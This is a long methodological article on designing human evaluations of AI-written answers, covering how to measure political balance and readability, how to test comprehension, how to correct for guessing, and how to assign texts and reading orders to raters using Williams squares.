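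Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) earlier suggested a narrower question, asking people on each side whether an answer includes a fair representation of their view, even if it also represents other views. The advantage is that raters judge the position they know best. However, a supporter of the charge could truthfully say yes to the congestion answer, even though it refers to grumbling drivers.

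Researchers could also count how many viewpoints an answer covers. Stray and colleagues object that such a score rises with every added viewpoint, even though the answer gets longer and harder to read.

### The hostile media effect

People with strong opinions on an issue tend to see neutral coverage of it as biased against their side. Stray and colleagues, citing a 2015 review of three decades of research, describe this "hostile media effect" as widely replicated. A text can therefore get low marks for fairness without being unfair.

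The effect can make an average slant score misleading. Suppose an answer gives equal space to the cases for and against the congestion charge. If supporters rate it one point towards the opponents, and opponents rate it one point towards the supporters, the average is zero. An answer that everybody considers neutral also averages zero, and only separate scores for each side distinguish the two.

Hostile media perceptions cannot explain the main finding of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Such perceptions alone would have led Democrats to see the models as leaning right, but Democrats mostly saw them as leaning left. The effect may help explain why Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats may also have overlooked some slant because they agreed with it.

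In the example study, the effect matters less for comparing systems than for interpreting a single score. If opponents of the charge tend to see hostility in every answer, they will mark down systems A, B and C alike, and the differences between the systems will largely remain. But an average of 3.4 out of 5 from opponents is hard to interpret on its own. It might be poor, or it might be about as high as they would rate any fair answer. To find out, researchers can write a few carefully balanced answers, mix them in with the others and see how each side rates them.

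### Mirrored requests and kinds of bias

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares how a system treats two people who want opposite things. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), each test consists of two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For the congestion charge, one might ask for a persuasive essay in favour and the other for a persuasive essay against. A grader then checks three things:

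- Even-handedness is whether both answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are cases where the system declines to help.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own two models scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

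Grok's score is compatible with the late-summer round in which American raters found it the most left-slanted model. The versions and settings may have differed, but even the same model could produce both results. It could write equally good essays for and against a congestion charge on request, and still answer "Yes" whenever someone asks whether a city should have one. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness although only 46% of its answers acknowledged opposing views, partly because many of the requests were for a one-sided argument.

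Mirrored requests are also difficult for crowd raters. Each rater has to read two texts to give one rating, and will usually disagree with one of them. A rater who supports the charge may find the essay in favour more convincing simply because they agree with it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, breaks bias down into specific faults. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

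- User invalidation is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is language that echoes the user's political stance and amplifies it.
- Personal political expression is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage is emphasising one legitimate perspective and omitting others, when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
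- Political refusal is declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

The test has about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 gave each answer a bias score from 0 to 1. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score.

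The list is useful for a crowd study because the faults on it are fairly concrete. The congestion answer shows at least two of them, since it gives a flat "Yes" and doesn't mention poorer drivers. Raters who look for particular faults may be less swayed by a general impression of the text, although they can't notice that an argument is missing unless they already know it exists. They also need to see the user's question, because they can't judge invalidation or escalation without it.

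### Language models as graders

Neither company used human raters for its main results. Anthropic defends its choice partly by citing consistency. On whether two answers were even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings matched GPT-5's for 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1's for 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs were even-handed. Two graders who each label 90% of pairs "even-handed" at random will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The human figure of 85% could therefore be close to chance or well above it. If the human graders had different politics, some of their disagreement may have been legitimate, in which case the models' greater consistency would be a drawback.

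Models can also agree on most pairs and still apply different standards. In an appendix on 250 of the prompts, Anthropic explains that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or in which one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude marked both kinds down. Most opponents of a congestion charge who asked for an essay and got only a remark about complexity would presumably agree with Claude.

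Hall objects to companies using their own models to judge bias. A model may fail to detect biases that it acquired in training. His team also found that models' grades often differed from how Americans judged the same answers. Even if the grades were accurate, he argues, the public would not trust a company to grade its own model.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the first objection some support in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. The models they tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that made these errors would exaggerate the left slant of other models. Anthropic's use of an OpenAI grader partly answers the worry about self-grading, but models from different companies may still make the same errors.

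The best argument against surveys of this size is their cost. Hall himself told Harrison in May 2025 that they are too expensive to run regularly. He suggested that companies could survey small groups and train models to predict their reactions, but said that models could not yet do this accurately. Newer models are much better at some related tasks. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 labels in a newspaper's study of chatbot answers. But those labels only recorded whether an answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Identifying the arguments in an answer is easier than predicting whether people who hold a position will feel that the answer presented it fairly.

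### Which questions have two sides

The Washington Post based its test of AI chatbots on the questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had developed (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time.

The LessWrong post reran the test and found that the result depended heavily on how the Post had set it up. The Post had limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Under those instructions, the Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, and the rerun got a similar figure. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 16% after the LessWrong post also dropped questions on which few people take one of the two positions, such as whether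 the United States should conquer territory for its resources. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% to zero over the same steps.

The word limit matters for any study that measures readability and balance together. The congestion answer has 27 words and would have met the Post's limit, but it has hardly any room for the case against the charge. If the example study told its systems to write very short, simple answers, readability scores would rise, balance scores would fall, and the balance scores would be a poor guide to how the systems behave in ordinary use. The researchers should collect answers at the length that users normally get.

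The dropped questions raise a harder problem, because someone has to decide which positions deserve a fair hearing. The post kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Stray and colleagues also prefer to go by how many people hold a position rather than how plausible it seems in the abstract. The example study can simplify this rule by keeping a question only if at least 30% of people in the recruiting survey take each side. Otherwise, it would struggle to find three raters per side.

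### When the facts are settled

Popularity is a reasonable test for opinions about policy but a bad one for facts. Suppose traffic counts showed beyond doubt that a congestion charge had cut traffic. Opponents of the charge might rate an answer that reported this plainly below a vaguer one that called the evidence disputed. Developers who tuned a system on those ratings would teach it to be vague.

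Hall accepts the point about his own method. He thinks models should set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. His example of getting this wrong is from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini said that was for each person to decide. However, the LessWrong post argues that a model can sound liberal to Americans just by reporting what experts think about climate change, vaccines and tariffs.

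Stray and colleagues reply that they restricted their study to questions of value, so they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. They also doubt that many real controversies are purely factual, because people disagree about which sources to believe. Finally, they expect raters to check the facts themselves. If an answer includes a misleading argument, raters on the other side should object and the answer's approval should drop.

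The last reply is the weakest because the authors have not yet tested it. It requires raters to recognise misleading claims, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more factual errors when the writing sounded confident. Opponents of the charge may well catch a false claim about its benefits, because they have a reason to look. A false claim that suits both sides, or that neither side knows much about, could easily go unnoticed.

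False balance annoyed some of Stray and colleagues' participants. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But such complaints were rare. Participants gave balanced answers very low ratings only 4% of the time, and about a tenth of the comments on those ratings mentioned false balance, or roughly 0.4% of all ratings of balanced answers. The figure would surely be higher for a balanced answer on whether vaccines cause autism.

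Harrison points out that a neutral stance on questions of value can reinforce the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant. Stray and colleagues consider a related criticism, that equal treatment of unequal groups helps the stronger one. They answer that equal approval gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. Neither this answer nor any wording of a rating question will satisfy someone who thinks one side is simply right.

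Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether the congestion charge reduces traffic is a matter of evidence, but whether that reduction justifies the burden on poorer drivers is a value judgment. A good answer can be definite about the effect on traffic and even-handed about whether the charge is justified. Raters from both sides are the right people to judge the even-handedness, and the researchers should have someone with relevant knowledge check the facts separately.

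### The balance question for the example study

The example study will use a fairness question. Slant would not work well because some of its 24 issues do not divide people by party, and approval would overlap too much with readability. Mirrored requests would need a different set of texts. For the congestion charge, raters see this:

> How fairly or unfairly does this answer treat the arguments for and against the charge?
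>
> Very unfairly / unfairly / neither fairly nor unfairly / fairly / very fairly
>
> Ignore how well the answer is written and whether you agree with it. An answer can be fair even if it includes arguments you reject.

The question mentions the arguments on both sides because raters given the statement "This AI response is fair" could consider only their own side's arguments. Supporters of one side may still not notice what is missing, but the wording at least prompts them to look. Every answer on the scale has a label, and none needs to be reverse-scored.

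The rubric can reuse the three example answers about school uniforms from the readability question. Both fair answers should be labeled "very fairly", to show raters that dense writing does not affect the score, and the one-sided answer should be labeled "very unfairly". The researchers should add a fourth example that is equally one-sided in the other direction. Otherwise, they would seem to be accusing one side of unfairness.

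In the pilot, participants should also say what, if anything, each answer left out. An opponent of congestion charges who marks the congestion answer "very unfairly" and says it left out the cost to poorer drivers has understood the question. One who gives the same mark because "these charges are a scam" is rating the policy rather than the answer. If several people do that, the question needs rewording.

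## Testing whether readers understood the text

Most readers will find the congestion answer easy to read, and many will finish it believing that opponents simply dislike paying. Nothing in the text would make them doubt this, because readers can tell when they don't understand a word or sentence but not when an argument has been left out.

Psychologists have measured how well people judge their own understanding. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each, and then take a test on each. Researchers measure how often a participant's ratings and test scores put two texts in the same order, using a correlation called gamma, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports an average gamma of about 0.25 to 0.27. Leaving out ties, a gamma of 0.27 means people correctly pick which of two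 texts they understood better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

According to *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, gamma rose to about 0.70 when adults wrote keywords for each text some time after reading it, before making their judgments. Researchers could also ask for keywords before the readability question, but the ratings would then depend on memory as well as how easy the text felt.

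Many studies of AI-written text, including the two described here, collect ratings without testing what readers learned. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), thirteen people, including two of the study's authors, rated summaries of medical evidence. The median readability rating was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 people received either a manufacturer's description of a treatment app or a version simplified by GPT-4o. For an insomnia app, people's ratings of their own understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the simplified text, and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original.

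### Measuring the text or screening the rater

Researchers use comprehension questions to screen raters and to measure how understandable a text is, but the same question rarely suits both purposes. A screening question should be so easy that everyone who read the text gets it right, even if the text is badly written. An example is "Was this answer about a charge for drivers or a tax on sugary drinks?" A question that measures the text must be hard enough that an attentive reader could get it wrong, because otherwise every text would score the same.

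If researchers use a question meant to measure comprehension to screen out raters, they can no longer use it to compare how well readers understood the texts. Suppose 100 people read each of two texts, and 80 answer the question correctly for the first text but only 50 for the second. If the researchers discard everyone who answered incorrectly, both texts will show perfect comprehension. The second text's readability score will probably rise too, because it now comes only from the 50 people who could follow it.

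### Building the test

Test writers first have to decide which facts a reader should take away, and people disagree about that. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote ten questions about each of 119 medical abstracts, and medical annotators kept four per abstract, favouring questions about a study's purpose and results over its methods. On ten abstracts that all three annotators worked through, their choices overlapped by 41%, or roughly two questions out of four, and they settled the differences by discussion. It is best to choose the questions before looking at any system's text, because questions drawn from one text will favour that text.

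Wrong options can be informative if they reflect different mistakes. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used questions with three grades of wrong answer. According to one passage, a drone that loses radio contact will crash into the ground. A reader who chose "It will crash into an obstacle" had found the right sentence but misunderstood it. One who chose "It will automatically return to its launch site" showed no sign of having understood the passage.

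Agrawal and Carpuat also added a fifth option, that the passage did not support the question or its answers. This option shows when a system has deleted a fact, which could otherwise be mistaken for a reader's misunderstanding. Readers chose it for at least 14% of questions even with the best automatic system. The systems tested are old, but any system that shortens or simplifies text can still leave out information.

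A question doesn't test understanding of a text if people can answer it without reading the text. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, had six German speakers answer questions about ten news articles, first without the article and then with it. Seeing the article raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on questions written by people, 26 on questions written by GPT-4 and 19 on questions written by Llama 2, an older open model. Questions about well-known events were the easiest to guess. Questions of the form "What does the text say about …?" were harder to guess because every option could be plausible.

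The six participants also rated the quality of the questions. Their ratings correlated with how answerable a question was with the text, but not clearly with how guessable it was without it. Reviewers therefore can't be relied on to spot guessable questions, and researchers should test the questions on people who have not seen the text. They also need to test them on people who have, because some of the study's questions were hard even with the article. In those cases the answer key was wrong, the options were ambiguous or the article did not contain enough evidence.

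Researchers then have to decide whether the text stays on the screen. If it does, the test measures whether readers can work out the answer from the text, while hiding it also tests their memory. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tried both in a Google study with 4,563 participants, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. Hiding the text lowered scores by up to about 9 percentage points, but readers of simplified texts still scored about 4 points higher than readers of the originals. The choice mattered more in Pfafflin's study, where letting readers look back at the text more than halved the human translations' lead. In Google's pilot studies, the test seemed to become a search for the right sentence when long texts stayed on screen.

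### Recall and gap-filling

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a reader may recognise an answer they could not have recalled unprompted. In a recall test, readers write down what they remember after the text is removed. Google's researchers stopped using written answers after their pilots because many were too short to be useful, possibly because paid participants wanted to finish quickly. Written answers are also awkward to score, since counting the words they share with the text penalises good paraphrases. It is better to list the key facts in advance and count how many each answer includes. A sensible approach is to use multiple-choice questions for every text and ask for a sentence or two of recall for one of them.

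A cloze test removes words at a fixed interval, often every fifth word, and readers fill the gaps. Nobody has to write questions, and the procedure is the same for every text, which partly answers Carroll's objection that some comprehension tests are harder than others. But it largely tests whether the words are predictable. In the congestion answer, the gaps would fall on "traffic", "for", "grumble", "first" and "used". Anyone who speaks English can complete "at ___, but they soon get ___ to it" without knowing what the charge is for. Under the strict rule that accepts only the original word, "complain" would be wrong in place of "grumble". Language models tend to use predictable words, so cloze scores may overstate how well readers understand their writing.

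### Correcting for guesses

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share *k* of readers know the answer and the rest choose at random among *m* options, the share who answer correctly is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) ÷ (1 − 1/*m*)

With four options, 70% correct implies that (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%, knew the answer.

People rarely guess at random, though. If 40% of those who have not seen the text can pick the right answer, that figure should replace 1/*m*, and 70% correct implies that only (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or 50%, of readers learned the answer from the text. The correction widens the differences between texts but does not change their order if they share the same questions. A score well below the guessing rate suggests that readers learned something false from the text.

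### When ratings and comprehension came apart

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each. One prompt set no particular aim, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four. The raters were 150 Mechanical Turk workers without medical training, who each saw only one of the seven versions.

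Workers read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's purpose, methods and results. They then rated how easy the summary was to understand and how well organised it was. The summary disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated the summary's informativeness, background information and faithfulness. The researchers collected 1,750 responses, of which 1,346 were complete.

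Workers rated the versions similarly. The only significant difference from the human summaries was a lower score for background information for GPT-4's "informative" version. The version GPT-4 wrote to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. Yet workers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries than after reading GPT-4's. Three readability formulas, however, scored all the GPT-4 versions as easier to read than the human ones.

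The recall test did not confirm the human summaries' lead. Workers recalled slightly more from some of the GPT-4 versions, but the difference was not significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless cites recall as further evidence for the human summaries.

The multiple-choice result has weaknesses too. Each version had only about 21 workers, so a few careless ones could have lowered its score. Llama 3 wrote the questions, and if it worked from the human summaries, the questions would have favoured them.

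When a worker rated a summary one standard deviation higher for simplicity, they scored about 4 percentage points higher on the questions. That link may be inflated, because workers answered the questions before giving the rating, and a hard question could have made the summary seem harder.

Workers' claims to expertise were a worse guide to whether they understood the text. Only 21% of those who called themselves experts on a topic got all three questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. Many of the self-described experts were probably clicking through without reading carefully, since they tended to spend less time on the task and the study had excluded people with medical training.

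### Why other studies found the opposite

In several other experiments, readers learned more from AI-written text, possibly because it contained more of the tested facts or made them more prominent. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts or in a summary by GPT-4o. Readers of the summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions. However, the prompt for the summary had included a set of questions about the strike and their answers, which indicated which facts to include.

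Their second experiment largely removed that advantage. About 1,900 people read about the strike and a 1968 student protest movement, either in Wikipedia articles edited to a similar length or in GPT-4o summaries. The researchers chose three questions per event that readers could answer from any version. The difference was again 0.48 standard deviations, so the prompt alone does not explain the first result. But the experiment covered only two events, so the difference may partly reflect how dense those two Wikipedia articles were.

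GPT-4o also wrote a liberal and a conservative version of each summary, and readers of either version still outscored readers of Wikipedia. A slanted text can evidently teach facts well, so a good score on a factual test doesn't show that a text is balanced.

The human text used for comparison probably matters more. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's text with text by people who had set out to explain research to the public. Guidroz and colleagues compared simplified texts with originals such as research papers and contracts. Simplification by Google's Gemini raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The questions had five options, so the correction for guessing gives 30% and 35%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points on biomedical papers, where many of the original scores were low, and 3.5 to 5.5 points on law, finance, and aerospace and computing. Participants also became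 significantly more confident about texts on biology and literature, where the paper does not report a clear gain in accuracy.

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) also used demanding human texts. Scientists publishing in the journal PNAS write a short statement of their paper's significance, intended to be clear to scientists in other fields. GPT-4 wrote its own statements from the papers' abstracts, and 250 people each read five statements, some by GPT-4 and some by scientists. They answered one multiple-choice question about each statement and summarised it in their own words. Ratings and comprehension agreed in this study, as readers understood GPT-4's statements better and rated them about one point clearer on a seven-point scale.

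The effect is probably smaller for typical papers, because Markowitz chose the 20 pairs in which GPT-4's version and the scientists' version differed most in their use of common words. The strongest result came from the readers' own summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded these summaries and may have given extra credit for wording like their own.

Readers' knowledge may explain some of the variation. *Know Your Audience* (2024) found that the simplest summaries were most helpful to people who knew least about a topic, while more knowledgeable readers might skip information in them. Two studies could therefore get different results from the same texts if one recruited more people who were new to the subject.

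The models have also improved. Chan and colleagues, whose team includes Guo, had 50 people read three expert-written medical summaries and then three that GPT-5.2 had tailored to questions they asked it. Comprehension scores rose from 9.03 to 9.83 out of 12. Readers always saw the tailored summaries second, after chatting with the model about the topic, so practice and extra information may account for some of the gain. Ratings barely correlated with comprehension (0.08 at most), though with so few people the true correlation could be as high as 0.3.

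The most plausible explanation for the differing results is that AI text helps most when the alternative is hard to read, and much less when someone has already written a good explanation for the public. Better models can't fully account for the difference, because Markowitz and Guo both used GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and a repeat of Guo's study with a current one could well favour the AI summaries.

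### Two questions for the example study

The example study can use comprehension questions to check balance as well, by testing whether an answer leaves readers able to state each side's case. Before looking at any system's answers, the researchers ask a few supporters and opponents of the congestion charge for their main argument, and write the correct options from what they hear. Raters then see two questions beside the text, with the options in random order and without the labels on the left:

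| | Going by this answer, why do supporters want the charge? | Going by this answer, why do opponents object to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It would cut traffic and pay for better buses | It would fall hardest on people who must drive to work and can least afford it |
| Caricature | The city wants money, and drivers are easy to charge | Drivers dislike paying, but would soon get used to it |
| Wrong | It would pay for wider roads into the centre | It would take money away from the buses |
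| Wrong | It would make parking in the centre cheaper | It would force shops to open later |
| Omitted | The answer does not say | The answer does not say |

These questions test the text, so a "wrong" answer is not a reason to exclude a rater. A careful reader of the congestion answer should get the first one right. On the second, readers who notice that the answer omits the opponents' real argument will choose "The answer does not say", and the rest will mistake the caricature for that argument and choose it.

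Opponents already know their own argument and may choose it from memory. The most useful responses are therefore those about the other side's argument, which are supporters' responses to the second question and opponents' responses to the first. The researchers should also try both questions on about 30 people from each side who have not read any of the answers, with "I don't know" as the last option. That is enough people to identify a question that most can answer without reading and to give a rough guessing rate.

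The questions also teach raters to look for each side's main argument, which would change how they rate the next text for balance. The example study therefore gives the questions to a second group of 72 people, who each read six texts but do not rate them. After the sixth text, the researchers hide it and ask for one sentence on each side's case, to see whether readers can produce the arguments and not just recognise them.

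With 24 texts per system and six readers per text, each system gets 144 responses about the other side's case. Suppose 65% are correct for system A and 44% for system B, and 30% of people get the questions right without reading anything. After correcting for that 30%, about 50% of A's readers learned the other side's case from the text, but only 20% of B's did. If B still gets the higher ratings for fairness, the raters may be responding to its tone.

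## Deciding who sees which text, and in what order

The simplest way to assign the 72 texts in the example study is to let anyone who signs up rate as many as they like. Many platforms, including Mechanical Turk, work this way by default, as Riley, Deutsch and colleagues note in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). The scores then depend partly on who happened to rate which texts, and in what order.

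### What goes wrong without a plan

Some raters are much harsher than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. This did not bias the comparison between teams, because every rater scored every submission and a harsh rater lowered all the teams' scores alike. A crowd study has too many texts for every rater to score them all. If the harshest rater scores fifteen of system A's answers and only two of system B's, the comparison will unfairly favor B.

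Questions also differ in difficulty. It is probably easier to write a fair answer about a congestion charge than about abortion. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tests in which some systems skipped some of the items. When every system answered every item, ranking by simple averages gave the true order. In the worst case, with a third of the results missing and a wide range of difficulty, the correlation between this ranking and the true order fell to 0.81. Kang deliberately gave a weak system only easy items, so results missing by chance would distort the ranking less. The example study avoids the problem by having all three systems answer all 24 questions.

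Earlier texts can push a rating in either direction. A mediocre answer may look better after a terrible one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the rater may stay too close to the last score, so that the mediocre answer scores lower after a terrible one, which is called assimilation. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports an example of contrast, in which one annotator who had just rated several highly subjective texts in a row tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise.

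Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found assimilation in ratings of machine translations, meaning that a translation's score shifted toward the score of the one before it. At least 15 Mechanical Turk workers scored each batch of 100 translations. Translations that came after a low-scoring one averaged 0.18 standard deviations lower than those after a high-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all read the translations in the same order. The bias probably didn't affect the systems' overall scores, since that order mixed their translations at random, but it did affect the scores of individual translations.

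There is less evidence that raters tire during short tasks. Among the better workers in the same data, the previous score had about three times as much influence in the first third of a batch as in the last third, which suggests that people were still learning to use the scale early on. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* that raters agreed with each other as much in the second half of a 25-minute session as in the first. Fatigue is a more serious worry in studies like *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where each participant spent about 60 hours rating answers.

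Raters in the example study read only six texts and may still be settling in when they finish, so they should start with a practice text that does not count towards any system's score.

### Which rater gets which texts

The researchers first divide the 24 questions into four blocks of six, each with a similar mix of heated and milder topics. They then make three lists from each block. In the first block, where question 1 is the one about the congestion charge, the lists look like this:

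| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| List 2 | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| List 3 | C | A | B | C | A | B |

Each list has two texts from each system and never repeats a question. Each of the block's 18 texts is on exactly one list, and the four blocks give 12 lists. Each of the 72 raters reads one list, with six raters per list, so every text gets six ratings. A rater who marks everything one point too low takes two points off each system's total, so the comparison between systems does not change.

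*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used a similar plan for 60 reasoning problems. The researchers sorted the problems into four groups of 15 and drew each participant's tasks from different groups, so nobody saw the same problem twice.

Keeping questions from repeating tends to make a study's results harder to replicate. Riley and colleagues simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 expert ratings of translations, and measured how often a repeat study would confirm all the significant differences that the first found. In one of their two datasets, this happened about twice as often when a single rater judged every system's translation of the same passage as when raters received translations without this rule. Giving each rater equal numbers from each system, but on different passages, also helped a great deal, though generally less. The example study uses the second arrangement.

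The first arrangement would suit professional translators, who can check every translation against the original, but it is riskier for rating balance. A rater who has just read an answer that discusses poorer drivers will notice that the congestion answer leaves them out, so its score would depend on what the rater had read before it. Reading order would also affect readability scores, because a second text on the same topic is easier to follow.

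Each list also needs three raters from each side on every question, though not the same three each time. If opinion divides evenly on all six questions, and people's positions on them are unrelated, about one in 1,100 random groups of six will meet this requirement. If every question divides 70 to 30, about one in 25,000 will. But 100 people can form more than a billion groups of six, so a short program can find suitable ones once the recruiting survey has recorded everyone's positions. The researchers should also keep spare raters available, because a rater who drops out needs a replacement with the same positions.

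### The order of the six texts

The six raters who share a list should each read it in a different order. One way to choose the orders is to use a Latin square, which puts each text in each place once. In an ordinary Latin square, one text can still follow another too often, as an example in Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* shows. With four texts, the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 put every text in every place, but text 2 comes straight after text 1 in three of the four, so a terrible text 1 would mostly affect the ratings of text 2.

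Williams (1949) solved this problem in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. In a Williams square, each text takes each place once and also directly follows each other text once. An even number of texts needs one square and an odd number needs two, which makes six texts per rater more convenient than five or seven. The statistical software company SAS gives this square for six:

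| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers number the six texts on each list at random, and the body of the table shows these numbers. Text 3, for example, comes first for rater 3 and directly follows texts 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 for the other raters. Over all 12 lists, each system's texts come right after each other system's texts 48 times. If system C writes terrible answers, texts from A and B are therefore rated right after them equally often.

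Mathur and colleagues recommend a simpler method, which is to give each rater a separate random order. That also prevents bias on average, but with only six raters per list, any given text would have a one in three chance of never coming first. The square prevents this. The benefit is small for a system's score, which combines 24 texts, and larger for the score of a single text.

A Williams square balances only which text comes immediately before each one. According to Penn State, statisticians usually ignore effects from texts further back, because these tend to be negligible when the immediate effects are negligible. The Estonian annotator's experience is a reason for some caution, since the scores shifted only after a run of several texts.

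Supporters and opponents also need to read each text at about the same place in the order, on average. It is better to give supporters rows 1, 3 and 5 of the square and opponents rows 2, 4 and 6, which makes each text's average place 3.3 for one side and 3.7 for the other. The sides swap rows on the next list, so that neither always has the same orders. The last three rows are the first three read backwards, so if supporters had the first three and opponents the last three, supporters would read text 2 second on average and opponents would read it fifth. Any effect of order would then look like a disagreement about the text.

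This split may not work for all six questions at once, because two raters who agree on one question may disagree on another. But there are only 720 ways to assign six orders to six raters, so a program can try them all and keep the most even one.

### One text at a time or two together

The raters in the example study see one text at a time. The main alternative is to have them compare two answers to the same question. Gienapp and colleagues tested this on a large scale with CrowdRAG-25, a collection of answers to search queries. Either people or GPT-4o wrote each answer from retrieved documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

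The comparisons covered 65 topics. Each topic had six answers of about 250 words, three by hired writers and three by GPT-4o. Five Prolific raters judged each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven questions, such as which answer "is easier to follow". In total, 420 people made 47,320 judgments. As a check, other raters scored 47 of the answers one at a time on four-point scales.

The comparisons cost $3,673 in total, including pilots and fees, or about 8 cents per judgment. The single ratings cost $205, or about 12 cents each. At those prices, covering one topic would still cost more with comparisons (about $41) than with single ratings (about $26), because six answers make 15 pairs.

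*n* systems make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for each question. Three systems make three pairs, so the example study would need the same number of judgments whether raters compared texts in pairs or rated them one at a time, though comparisons would involve twice as much reading. Ten systems would make 45 pairs.

Raters also agreed more on comparisons than on single ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for comparisons averaged 0.19 at first and rose to 0.41 when the researchers removed roughly the weakest quarter of raters, as estimated by a statistical model. Alpha for single ratings was 0.21 after the same correction.

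Part of that gap may arise because alpha counts a harsh rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank the texts the same way. In *Too Late to Prune*, alpha was close to zero although the raters' team scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Asking raters to compare texts cancels out differences in harshness, but so does giving every rater two texts from each system, at least when the aim is to compare systems.

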